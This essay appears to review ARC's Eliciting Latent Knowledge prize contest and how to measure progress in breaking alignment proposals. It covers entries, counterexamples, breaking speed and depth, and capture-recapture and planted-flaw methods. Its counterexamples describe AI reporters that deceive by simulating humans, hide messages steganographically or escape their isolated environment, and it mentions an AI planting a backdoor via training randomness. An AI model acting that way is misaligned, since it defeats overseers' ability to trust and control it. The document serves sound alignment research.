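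Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first batch of prizes, is the only winner listed under the proposal that uses this difference. Training would penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. The builder can measure how much the world has changed by comparing the predictor's internal states. The penalty applies when two states are close together but the reporter's answer *r(z)*, where *z* is the predictor's state, is very different for each. The builder can limit the penalty to questions whose answers ought to change smoothly, such as where an object is.

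ARC replied that two nearby states needn't describe similar worlds. The predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes what it describes. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly between nearby states, and a human simulator could easily be smoother.

The builder could respond by training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, so that small changes in its state always produce small changes in the forecast observations. It isn't clear that such a representation exists in general, and small changes in the world itself can have large effects. ARC gave the example of a rolling ball whose position a few seconds later jumps when its momentum changes slightly. A smoothness test based on forecasts would fail in that case even if the predictor's state was perfectly smooth. ARC allowed that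 somebody might find a definition of continuity that favours the direct translator, but it hadn't seen one and couldn't find one itself.

### Training reporters one after another

For a simple enough predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. Several winners proposed starting with such a predictor and training a series *M₁, M₂, …, M_N*, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a matching series of reporters *R₁, R₂, …, R_N*. Training would require each change from one reporter to the next to be simple, but the last reporter itself could be complex. Switching from honest translation to human simulation always adds at least some fixed amount of complexity. If the steps between predictors are small enough, updating an honest reporter should add less than that, so the last reporter should still be honest. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly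 hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because it needs only small updates.

The counterexample is a predictor that learns a completely new way of forecasting. ARC illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off according to simple rules. Someone can predict the grid cell by cell or by following the moving patterns known as gliders, and there may be no obvious halfway point between the two methods. A predictor could still move gradually from one method to the other by averaging their forecasts and increasing the weight on the new one. The direct translator can't change gradually, because it needs a whole new component to interpret the new method as soon as that method has any weight. If a component that simulates a human is simpler, training will favour adding that instead, and the resulting reporter will be honest about only some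 of the predictor's knowledge.

ARC considered a repair on the builder's behalf. A predictor that used both methods might itself need to translate between them, for instance to examine one part of the grid more closely, and the reporter could use that translation. ARC answered that it was already assuming that honest translation was more complex than either forecasting method. It could then easily assume as well that the predictor gains more by improving the new method than by learning to translate, and that the new method eventually replaces the old one. Each step is plausible, but ARC's case for the second break depends on choosing a world in which the repair fails.

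### The other families

The table lists most of the remaining families. ARC discussed some under the heading of prizes or honorable mentions, and grouped others together without saying what they had won.

| Proposal | Counterexample | ARC's heading |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter if another model could use it to predict people's behaviour | A human simulator so scrambled that no other model can use its workings | Honorable mention |
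| Penalise a reporter that a simple change would make work with many predictors | The same kind of scrambling | Honorable mention |
| Make the reporter depend on few of the predictor's internal values | Sometimes fewer values are enough to predict what people will believe than to find out what is true | Prize |
| Compress the predictor's state so that it can answer questions but can't reveal what people will believe | The compressor simulates a person itself and stores the resulting beliefs | Prize |
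| Use the reporter to change one fact inside the predictor, then check whether the consequences make sense | The reporter treats any such change as a coded instruction to simulate a person describing an imaginary case | Prize |
| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a model that reasons like a person | The predictor describes an invented scene in which a computer runs the calculation it needs | Prize |
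| Train on increasingly careful judges and extrapolate to the truth | The reporter imitates a still more careful judge, who also misses some tampering | Other |
| Train in simulations where people know the true answers | Realistic simulations are too hard to build, and honesty may not carry over to the real world | Other |
| Remove random parts of the evidence | The human simulator makes its best guess about what is missing | Other |
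| Reward answers that help a person predict the video | The human simulator's answers help more, because they fit how that person thinks the world works | Other |
| Select reporters that agree with each other | Human simulators benefit from the agreement too | Other |

The entries on internal values show how hard it is to count counterexamples. If the reporter can choose which values to look at, the design fails on almost exactly the same counterexample as a proposal in the ELK report. If the builder fixes the choice in advance, the reporter may be unable to answer, because the predictor may store a given fact in a different place each time. If training gives many reporters random selections of values, any selection large enough for honest translation may also be large enough for human simulation. ARC said that the counterexample to the first of these designs wasn't the one in its report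 but had an identical structure, so it was unclear whether such entries deserved a prize. Most of them contained other ingredients that needed a more complicated counterexample, so ARC didn't have to decide.

ARC was also more confident in some of its counterexamples than in others. One required a compressor to simulate a person in a particular way, and it wasn't clear that a compressor could, because the most straightforward version would have to list every possible world. ARC thought the proposal this counterexample targeted did make a dishonest reporter's job harder, but under the worst-case standard it counts as broken, just as a hopeless proposal would.

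ARC said that in judging the contest it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the first and second halves, and had no doubt made mistakes that it lacked the time to correct. It also warned that the lack of a prize wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value. ARC was both breaker and judge, so it had to decide whether its own counterexamples were new enough to earn the builder a prize.

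### Breaks that entrants disputed

A breaker can scramble a human simulator completely by appealing to *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a cryptographic technique that would make a program's workings useless to anyone who examined them. A commenter pointed out how much computation this would take. By one estimate, obfuscating a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers would take about 10²⁷ years. ARC replied that, in theory, obfuscation only multiplies a program's size by a constant factor, while the gap in complexity between the human simulator and the direct translator can be as large as the breaker likes. It added that weaker scrambling would also defeat the proposals it had received. The commenter conceded that the counterexample was valid under the contest's rules, but still disagreed with ARC about real systems, expecting that one neural network could learn to read another in practice.

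Another dispute was about whether a break existed at all. One entrant argued that a proposal of theirs had no known counterexample, although ARC had given it only an honorable mention. The proposal trains a model to work backwards from a question *Q* and an answer *A* to the predictor's internal state *z*, with a penalty for computation. To answer a question, the system asks which answer best accounts for the actual state, using Bayes' rule:

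*P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)*

If the answer is that there's a diamond on the pedestal, an honest model only has to generate the predictor's representation of a diamond. A dishonest one has to work out every situation in which a person would give that answer, and the entrant expected the penalty to rule out the dishonest model.

An ARC researcher replied that they had grouped the proposal with those that steganography defeats. The entrant objected that this model would gain nothing from hiding messages, because training rewards it for matching the true distribution of the predictor's states, and a code would make its score worse. After several exchanges, the researcher realised that they had been discussing a different submission by the same person. The researcher agreed that the entrant's approach seemed more promising than the versions steganography defeats, and sketched a new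 counterexample. They thought it would probably work, but said it wasn't yet a formal description. The entrant wasn't persuaded, because they didn't see what advantage the dishonest model in the sketch would have during training.

ARC therefore made its award before it had a specific counterexample to this proposal. The proposal may have been flawed anyway, and other commenters doubted that it would distinguish the real diamond from the one on the screen. But this round never finished if a break counts only when both builder and breaker accept it.

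The argument about hypothetical sensors was about who had the burden of proof. One prizewinner suggested that a separate AI system could write instructions for building each sensor. The predictor could then forecast the construction along with other events, instead of having to make sense of a description of something that didn't exist. The prizewinner thought that there were only finitely many kinds of sensor to consider, and that some could combine an action with an observation, for example by filming what happens to a bystander who walks into the room. They also couldn't think of a case in which tiny machines would escape detection by every tiny sensor before taking over the room. They asked ARC for a specific example, although ARC's rules required the builder, in this case the prizewinner, to show that no such case was possible.

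ARC also excluded one class of counterexamples from the contest. A trained reporter might itself search for ways to raise its score, including ways to break out of the isolated environment it runs in. ARC agreed that, in the worst case, this defeats every proposal in its own report, but said it would definitely pay $50,000 for a proposal if this was the only counterexample it could find. It called the choice of which counterexamples to tackle first "a complicated aesthetic judgment", and hoped to make enough progress on ELK that researchers could then work productively on this problem. A proposal could therefore have won despite a failure that ARC already knew about.

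### Hours spent

Several commenters on Karnofsky's post reported how much time they had spent. Karnofsky himself has almost no formal technical training, though he had talked about AI risk a great deal, including with Christiano. He estimated that he spent 20–30 hours in total, some of it while walking, and would have won $15,000 if his seat on ARC's board hadn't made him ineligible. He wasn't excited about his proposals as progress on alignment, but felt he now understood the report well enough to nitpick it.

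Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, had spent about 100 hours on it and came up with the initial idea for a proposal in under half an hour. She guessed that if she had started with the finished report, she would have needed about 10 hours to read it and come up with an equally good idea, and another 10 to turn that idea into an algorithm with a counterexample. She estimated that she would then have about a 50% chance of winning $5,000, which works out to about 40 hours per prize.

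Shah needed about five hours to get to know the report well, and one more to come up with his hypothetical-sensors proposal and its counterexample. He hadn't checked whether the proposal would have met the contest's standard, and Christiano later clarified it a good deal. The hour is still one of the few recorded times that include finding a counterexample, though Shah was attacking his own idea.

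Ben West, a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism who had never done technical safety research, took a week off work to work on the problem. He came up with a strategy that got past several counterexamples in the report but failed against a very similar one. He would have put his chance of getting that far at about a third, and thought that most of what he learned came in the first three days.

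Xu would consider it a good sign if a potential researcher with a technical degree who was new to alignment produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours, divided equally between reading, resolving confusions and looking for ideas. For someone who had already thought about alignment a lot, his figure was two to eight hours, and he expected many existing researchers to need less than one hour. These are a judge's expectations, not measurements, but they suggest that the time a builder needs depends heavily on how much the builder already knows.

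### How far the entries were independent

Many people may submit the same idea because each found it independently or because they had talked to each other. Entrants in this contest did talk to each other. One who had recently moved to Berkeley later recalled weekend retreats about ELK and people trading training strategies over lunch and dinner. This entrant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly 500 or more. The entrant benefited most from seeing the builder–breaker method in action, and also persuaded a friend to come and work on ELK. The friend later became a research resident at the AI company Anthropic. The entrant had some sympathy with the complaint that the contest had made people's thinking about alignment less independent, found ARC's case for the worst-case standard unconvincing, and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much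 they reduced the chance of disaster.

In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one recipient of a retroactive prize suggested that ARC give 25% of the money to Scott Viteri, because they thought they would have been only half as likely to have their idea without reading an earlier comment of his. They based the figure on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the people could have joined. If the prizewinner comes first, their expected contribution is half the prize and Viteri adds the other half. If Viteri comes first, he adds nothing, because his comment alone wins no prize. His average is therefore a quarter of the prize. Such borrowing would undermine any attempt to use the overlap between entries to estimate how many ideas or flaws remain undiscovered.

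### Early and late entries

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its first decisions while the contest was still running. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC had evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, all submitted before 14 January, and awarded $70,000. The announcement reports eight winners but lists only seven different names, one of them twice.

The first batch of results lists seven awards for 30 proposals, or 23%. If the final totals include this batch, the other 167 proposals won 25 prizes, or 15%, and the average prize fell from $10,000 to $7,200. The drop in the award rate is weak evidence that later builders were weaker or that ARC had become better at breaking proposals, because a gap of eight percentage points or more would appear about a quarter of the time even if every proposal had the same chance of a prize.

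The comparison has other problems. The rules let ARC add counterexamples during the contest, but ARC planned to withhold its summaries of proposals and their counterexamples until after the deadline, so it isn't clear how much harder it became to win. ARC said its standards shifted somewhat between the two halves. The entrants also changed. In a post on 5 January, Karnofsky urged people to try even if they had little background in alignment, and West didn't start until the week of 23 January. The units may also differ, because ARC counted "distinct" proposals in the first batch but not in the final total, and one of the seven awards was for more than one proposal. ARC's final results don't include the number of entrants, so nobody can calculate what share of them won in the second half.

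ARC's results leave out details that a record of verification capacity would need. They don't include the date of each submission or of its first counterexample, the number of entries in each family, the hours the judges spent, or whether two judges working separately would have reached the same verdict. ARC encouraged entrants to post their own submissions but chose not to publish them all, so outsiders can't rejudge the full set.

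ARC reached its decisions on the first batch of 30 proposals within about three weeks of receiving them. The contest opened in the week of 5 January, and by 26 January a commenter was congratulating Karnofsky on the result. However, those decisions were about prizes, and ARC could award one before it had worked out exactly how the proposal failed.

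## What speed and depth of breaking can reveal

If breakers in a future contest find counterexamples twice as fast as breakers do today, they may have become better at it, but they may also have worked longer hours or received worse proposals.

### Three reasons for a faster break

A simple model shows why the speed alone can't settle which explanation is right:

*breaks per week = hours of work per week × chance of finding a given flaw per hour × number of flaws*

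Suppose breakers spend 50 hours a week on a proposal with 2 flaws, and each hour gives them a 0.01 chance of finding any particular flaw. At first, they find an average of 50 × 0.01 × 2 = 1 flaw a week. Breakers who are half as good (a 0.005 chance per hour) also find one a week if the proposal has 4 flaws, or if it has 2 flaws and they work 100 hours a week. Someone who records only the number of breaks can't tell these cases apart.

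Software security researchers have the same problem. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, couldn't rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. In response, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* studied 7.5 years of vulnerability reports for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, and found that people reported flaws in the oldest code less and less often. But the reports don't record how many people were looking, for how long, or how skilled they were, so Ozment and Schechter couldn't say how much harder the flaws had become to find.

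The rate can also jump when the product hasn't become worse. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Firefox received 20–30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, so they didn't come from careless new code. Mozilla attributes the increase to more capable AI models and much better techniques for directing them. It also ran the models on many machines at once, so skill and the amount of work both increased, and the monthly totals don't show how much each contributed.

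Speed also depends on how familiar breakers are with the product. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. The median time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability was 110 days. In 62% of releases, the first vulnerability took longer to appear than the gap between the first and the second, even though the easy flaws should still have been there at the start. Releases that reused old code broke sooner. Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers first have to learn a system, and that this learning matters more at the start than the quality of the software.

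The ELK prize was an extreme case of this, since ARC probably already had counterexamples to many entries. If builders keep returning to familiar ideas, the time it takes to break a proposal will fall even if nobody gets better at judging new ones.

### Unbroken proposals

Unbroken proposals have no breaking time to record, but leaving them out makes proposals seem to break faster than they do. In a hypothetical group of ten proposals, six are broken after 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 12 weeks, and the other four are still unbroken after a year. The broken ones took an average of 5 weeks, but it took 8 weeks for half of the group to be broken.

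Statisticians call the four survivors *censored*. Their time to break is more than a year, but nobody knows how much more. Survival analysis, which medical researchers apply when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, uses this partial information.

This matters most when the proposals have different ages. Suppose a researcher follows 20 proposals and ten break in the first month. Five of the other ten are too recent to have been followed for longer than a month, and one of the remaining five breaks in the second month. Nine of the 20 (45%) are unbroken, but using that as the two-month survival rate counts the five recent ones as having survived two months. Leaving them out gives 4 of 15 (27%), which ignores that they survived the first month. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies together the share of followed proposals that survived each month, which here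 gives 10/20 × 4/5, or 40%.

If we averaged the time taken to break the broken proposals from each publication year, breakers would nearly always appear to be speeding up, because the slow breaks of recent proposals haven't happened yet. Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem when they compared versions of OpenBSD by counting only vulnerabilities reported within four years of a version's release, and only for versions at least four years old.

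The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that people stop following a proposal for reasons unrelated to its quality. That's doubtful for alignment proposals, because breakers may drop one that looks hopeless, leaving it on the record as unbroken.

### Days and hours of work

Counting hours of work helps with neglected proposals, since it excludes time when nobody is examining them. It can also change which of two proposals appears to have been broken faster. For example, one person might spend 2 hours a week on a proposal and break it after ten weeks. If 20 people spend 10 hours each on a similar proposal some years later and break it within a week, the second break takes less calendar time but 200 hours of work instead of 20.

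*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for software vulnerabilities, proposes measuring the time to the first useful finding at a given budget. The budget includes failed runs, computing costs and the work of building tools around the model. An AI breaker that produces a counterexample in a minute may have needed weeks of preparation.

To tell whether faster breaking comes from better breakers or worse proposals, researchers could give today's breakers the proposals from 2022. If they needed fewer hours than the original breakers, the quality of the proposals couldn't be the reason. The test would need proposals with flaws that the organisers know about and the breakers don't, but today's breakers can read the old counterexamples. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* makes the same objection to testing AI systems on known vulnerabilities,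 because knowing roughly where a flaw is removes most of the search. Even using ARC's unpublished submissions wouldn't avoid this problem, since ARC has published the counterexamples to the families that cover about 90% of them.

### A scale for depth

A break's depth can be graded by what the builder has to give up to recover from it.

| Depth | What the builder has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
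| A wording | Restate the proposal without changing the method | A proposal rewards "consistent" answers, and a reporter that says "yes" to everything qualifies (invented) |
| A version | Change part of the method but keep the central idea | The reporter hides messages in its choice of words, so the builder reduces each answer to its meaning |
| A family | Abandon the central idea, or show that the failure is impossible | A human simulator passes every test that relies only on an onlooker's labels |
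| The problem as posed | Change what counts as a solution | A breaker describes one simple, plausible world in which no training method could produce an honest reporter (invented) |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set rules for the ELK prize that roughly tested the depth of a break. The rules distinguished among breaks that ARC already had, breaks for which the breaker "would need to specify something new about the test case", and breaks that needed a new idea.

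This measures how new a counterexample is, not how much it rules out. The human simulator was the oldest counterexample on ARC's list and ruled out a huge class of methods. Breaking the smoothness penalty required a newer counterexample, but that one affected only a single winner's proposal. Novelty also depends on the date, because ARC's list could grow during the contest. An entry that required a new counterexample in January might not have required one in February.

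The depth of a break also depends on the builder. ARC accepted very broad ideas if the entrant also supplied a new counterexample to the whole category. Otherwise it wanted proposals precise enough that it would know how to implement them. A precise proposal gives breakers more details to attack than a broad one does. If builders learned to write more careful proposals, the average break might get shallower even if breakers were as good as before.

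### Why two judges may disagree about depth

One family of ELK entries tried to extrapolate from the verdicts of increasingly careful judges to the truth. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected that the model might instead imitate an even more careful judge. A builder can respond by numbering the judges and labelling each training example with its judge's number, so the model has to learn how verdicts change from one judge to the next. ARC expected such a model to learn how people had produced the data, and then to behave badly when given a judge number that this process could never produce.

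A grader could count these as two breaks, each of a single version, because the labels fix the first problem, or as one break of the whole family, because in both cases the model learns about human verdicts instead of the truth. ARC told entrants that a very general strategy for the breaker is to suggest that "you get what you train for", meaning that the model does whatever scores best in training. A grader who treated that as a single counterexample could go further and put most of the ELK breaks under it.

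Judges may also group proposals into families differently. ARC objected to reporters that read a fixed set of the predictor's internal values. The same objection counted against the proposal to change one fact inside the predictor and check the consequences, which ARC listed as a separate family. A judge's expectations can matter too. ARC suspected that better data couldn't solve ELK, and said in advance that it would hold clever ways of penalising behaviour to a higher bar.

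Researchers can measure this disagreement by having two people grade the same breaks separately. In an invented example, two judges each label 10 of 20 breaks deep and the rest shallow, and they agree on 14. If they had guessed, they would have agreed on about 10. They therefore achieved 4 of the 10 possible agreements beyond chance, which statisticians report as a kappa of 0.4. With so much disagreement, a small change in average depth from one year to the next would mean very little.

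The number of breaks also depends on who counts them. Ozment and Schechter counted closely related vulnerabilities as one if they were found within a few days of each other. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs under three public identifiers.

A checkable criterion would help. Mozilla bases its highest severity ratings on predictable signs in a crash, without building an attack to test whether the bug is exploitable. For proposals, judges could record whether the builder repaired the method within a fixed period while keeping its central idea. Someone would still have to judge what the central idea is, but the builder could state it when submitting the proposal.

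### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

*Capture–recapture* estimates how many flaws remain undiscovered. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They mark and release one catch, then later see how many animals in a second catch have marks. For a proposal, two teams search for flaws separately and then compare their lists.

In an invented example, the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it presumably found half of all the flaws. If its 10 flaws are half, the total is 20:

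*N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20*

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of flaws each team found, and *m* is the number both teams found. Together the teams found 16 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 4 undiscovered.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992. In an inspection, several people read a document to look for defects. The estimate helps a project decide whether to inspect the document again, which matters because inspections miss many defects. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a review that found inspections catch 57% of defects on average.

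The formula requires every flaw to be equally easy to find. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects, using two inspectors of average ability. When all the defects were easy to find, the median estimate from a version of the formula corrected for small samples was about 29. When 20 of the 30 were hard to find, the median fell to about 13. The inspectors mostly found the same easy defects, and the large overlap suggested few remained. When all the defects were hard to find and both inspectors were poor, they found no defect in common in 971 of 1,000 simulations, so the uncorrected formula would have divided by zero.

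*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on inspections by software professionals at NASA, using documents with known defects. The estimates were generally too low, and none of the models was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

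The teams also have to search independently, because if they think alike, they find the same flaws. Suppose there are 20 flaws in the example above, but the teams have 9 in common instead of 6. The estimate is then 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13. The teams have already found 13 different flaws, so almost none seem to be left, although 7 remain. Another 10 flaws that neither team has the concepts to recognise wouldn't change the estimate, because they wouldn't affect the overlap.

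Estimates of the size of the web have been too low in this way. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes how Lawrence and Giles made an estimate in 1998 from the overlap between six search engines. They noted that their result was a lower bound because the engines tended to index the same pages. A later analysis, which allowed some pages to be easier to find than others, gave a figure about 2.5 times as large.

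ELK entrants read the same report and talked to each other, so they were hardly independent. AI breakers may be even less so. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every security report he receives now involves AI, and that very detailed duplicates have become common. A hundred copies of one model could agree closely and all miss the same flaw.

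Other errors make the estimate too high. Teams that specialise in different kinds of flaw will overlap too little. Mistaken objections also raise the estimate, because they lengthen each team's list but are unlikely to appear on both. If each team in the original example added 4 mistaken objections of its own, the estimate would be 16 × 14 / 6, or about 37.

Large numbers of AI breakers could produce many mistaken objections. *PROBE* (2026), a study of AI agents that look for bugs in code, fitted a statistical model to the agents' reports. The model predicts that the number of different findings will keep growing as the agents make more runs. A program has a finite number of bugs, so if this growth continues, false findings will eventually make up nearly all of the combined list from all runs. To use invented numbers again, if a program had at most 50 real bugs and the agents had reported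 200 different ones, at least 75% would be false. The false share within a single run can be lower, because each run can report the same real bugs again.

Another method estimates the chance that the next break will expose a new flaw, using only one list of breaks, with repeats. The estimate is the number of flaws that appear exactly once divided by the total number of breaks. If 7 of 25 breaks exposed a flaw that appears nowhere else on the list, the chance is roughly 28%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tests this on simulated software with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%. The estimate is slightly too high on average, which makes it cautious. But it doesn't measure how many flaws are left, and under the worst-case standard a single flaw is enough to reject a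 proposal, even if almost nobody would ever think of it.

ARC's contest couldn't have supplied the data for either method. A contest needs only one counterexample to each entry, so the breaker has no reason to look for a second. To collect the data, the organisers would have to ask several teams to search for a fixed number of hours, keep their lists of counterexamples private and continue searching after finding the first one.

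### Planted flaws and sound controls

Organisers who already know which proposals are flawed can test breakers more directly. They insert a flaw into some proposals, mix these with sound ones, and don't tell the breakers which is which. The *hit rate* is the share of flawed proposals the breakers catch, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound ones they reject. If breakers caught 18 of 20 flawed proposals and rejected 3 of 20 sound ones, their hit rate would be 90% and their false-alarm rate 15%.

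Neither figure is enough alone, but together they deal with an ambiguity in the number of breaks. Briand and colleagues describe companies that compare the number of defects found in an inspection with a historical average. A high number may mean a poor document, while a low number may mean either a poor inspection or a good document. If the organisers know what is in the document, they can tell which.

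Software engineers have planted defects in programs since at least 1972, when Harlan Mills proposed using them to estimate how many real ones remained. If testers find 8 of 10 planted defects and 12 real ones, they have presumably found 80% of the real ones too, so there were about 15 in total. Other software researchers, cited by Briand and colleagues, argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, testers would find a larger share of the planted defects than of the real ones, and the method would underestimate how many real ones remain.

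One remedy is to use natural mistakes. Organisers could collect proposals in which the builders later found a flaw that they haven't yet published. There would be few such proposals, and the sample would include only flaws that somebody had managed to find.

Sound controls are harder to obtain because nobody has a solution to ELK that they know to be sound. Organisers could use narrower claims that somebody has proved, such as claims about a small, fully specified predictor, and present them like ordinary proposals. A breaker's false alarm would be a counterexample that contradicts itself, like the story about simulating atoms that Christiano had to withdraw. But breakers who raise few false alarms on small claims may raise more on a broad proposal about future AI systems.

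### What it means to survive

With the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, we can calculate how much confidence an unbroken proposal deserves. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and the breakers reject none of those but catch 90% of the 950 flawed ones, then 95 flawed proposals survive alongside the 50 sound ones. A survivor is therefore sound with probability 50/145, or about 34%. With a 99% hit rate, only 9.5 flawed proposals survive on average, and the probability rises to 50/59.5, or about 84%.

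In general, if *s* is the share of proposals that are sound, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

*P(sound | survives) = s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(1 − h)]*

All the inputs in this table are invented:

| Share sound | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0% | 12% |
| 5% | 90% | 0% | 34% |
| 5% | 99% | 0% | 84% |
| 5% | 99% | 50% | 72% |
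| 1% | 99% | 0% | 50% |

If breakers catch 90% of planted flaws but only 60% of natural ones, people who rely on the planted-flaw result will think a surviving proposal has a 34% chance of being sound when the real figure is 12%. These figures assume that 5% of alignment proposals are sound and that breakers never reject a sound one. False alarms change the chance less than missed flaws do. At a 99% hit rate, wrongly rejecting half of the sound proposals lowers it only from 84% to 72%, but the field loses half of the methods that would have worked. Nobody knows what share of proposals is sound. If it is 1% instead of 5%, a survivor has only a 50% chance of being sound, even with a 99% hit rate and no false alarms.

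The difference between catching 90% of flaws and catching 99% is important enough that an experiment should be able to detect it, but small experiments can't. If breakers catch 18 of 20 planted flaws, their true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99%, they would have to catch about 300 planted flaws in a row.

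In the simple model, more searching raises the hit rate. If a proposal has one flaw and breakers have a 0.01 chance of finding it each hour, the hit rate reaches 90% after about 230 hours and 99% after about 460. But if a tenth of flawed proposals fail for reasons that no current breaker can understand, the hit rate will never exceed 90%. If breakers halved the time they need to find all the other flaws, this limit would stay the same, and a proposal that survived a long search would be no more trustworthy than before.

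A second team has the same limit. Two teams that each catch 90% of flawed proposals catch 99% between them if their misses are unrelated. If the second team catches only half of the flawed proposals the first one missed, the combined rate is 95%, and a proposal that survives both has a 51% chance of being sound.

### What a usable log would record

To separate these explanations, organisers would have to record much more than ARC did:

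- every version of a proposal, with its date and the builder's statement of its central idea
- every search, including the ones that found nothing, with the hours spent and the date it ended
- who searched, how well they knew the topic and its published counterexamples, and which AI tools and how much computing they used
- every claimed counterexample, the builder's reply, and whether both sides accepted the outcome
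- which breakers found the same flaw, and whether they had been in contact
- separate grades for depth from at least two judges
- which proposals contained planted flaws or were sound controls, kept secret until the judges had finished

Unsuccessful searches are probably the easiest to forget. Without a record of them, a proposal that 20 people attacked for a month looks the same as one that nobody read.

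Organisers can't rely on breakers to fill in everything honestly. When curl was getting many poor AI-written security reports, Stenberg required people to declare on a new form whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. LWN also quotes the complaint that "every report is labeled critical", so breakers shouldn't grade the depth of their own breaks.

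Paying for breaks gives people a reason to exaggerate or invent them. The curl project paid for vulnerability reports until the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that payment gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg writes that reports have since arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and that the share his team confirms as vulnerabilities is back to 15–16%, at or above its 2024 level. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI tools were improving in the same months. Even at that rate, about five in six reports aren't confirmed as vulnerabilities, so the number of reports would still be a poor measure of the number of flaws.

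Paying for each break would encourage breakers to pick easy proposals and to present one counterexample as several. A bonus for speed would encourage them to submit the first objection they thought of instead of looking for one that defeats the whole family of proposals. Setting a target number of breaks wouldn't avoid the problem. Briand and colleagues warn that inspectors who have to find a minimum number of defects may stop when they reach it, whatever the quality of the document. Organisers could instead pay for correct verdicts on the planted flaws and sound controls and penalise false alarms, but breakers might then learn to recognise the test cases and neglect the real proposals. Paying by the hour would remove the reward for a false break but give breakers a reason to work slowly or overstate their hours.

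## Whether finding flaws shows that one can recognise a sound proposal

Suppose organisers kept a log like this for ten years, and breakers needed fewer and fewer hours to break comparable proposals. The breakers would have become better at finding flaws, but the field wouldn't necessarily have become better at recognising a sound proposal. Alignment researchers disagree about how far one skill is evidence of the other, and have mostly debated whether judging work is easier than doing it.

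### Leike's case that judging is easier

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) defends OpenAI's plan at the time, in which AI systems would produce alignment research and people would evaluate it. The plan depends on evaluation being easier than generation, and Leike thinks it usually is. For example, football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can judge their staff's work in far less time than it takes to do.

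Leike's closest comparison to alignment research is peer review. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, once had two committees review the same papers. Leike estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours. The committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, which he considers incredibly high for so little effort.

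Chance accounts for much of that figure. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, the two would have agreed on 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%, of them. Agreement of 77% therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.39. Two committees can also agree on a paper that is wrong. Leike claims only that reviewers can tell whether a paper is good enough for NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

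He also defends his view by pointing out that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else to use the solution, and every developer would have to find one independently. This consequence is a good reason to hope that evaluation is easier, but not evidence that it is.

In most of Leike's examples, people compare things by their general quality, and an occasional mistake does little harm. Alignment proposals are more like nutritional supplements, which he also mentions. Supplements often contain contaminants or lack the ingredients they claim, and buyers can't tell without expensive laboratory equipment, so the market fills up with bad ones. Buyers need to know that a supplement contains nothing harmful, and comparing it with other supplements doesn't help much with that.

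Leike himself lists exceptions. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He also doesn't know how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. Reviewers who have to decide whether code is safe before running it might find it easier to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw. He says the best sign of progress in conceptual work is whether other researchers think there has been any, and that they largely disagree. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike still extends the principle to alignment research in general, but his evidence is much stronger for research that people can test.

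### A program that halts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues against the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). Generating a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, is trivial for anyone who can program. Verifying that a program halts is impossible in general, because no procedure can determine this for every program.

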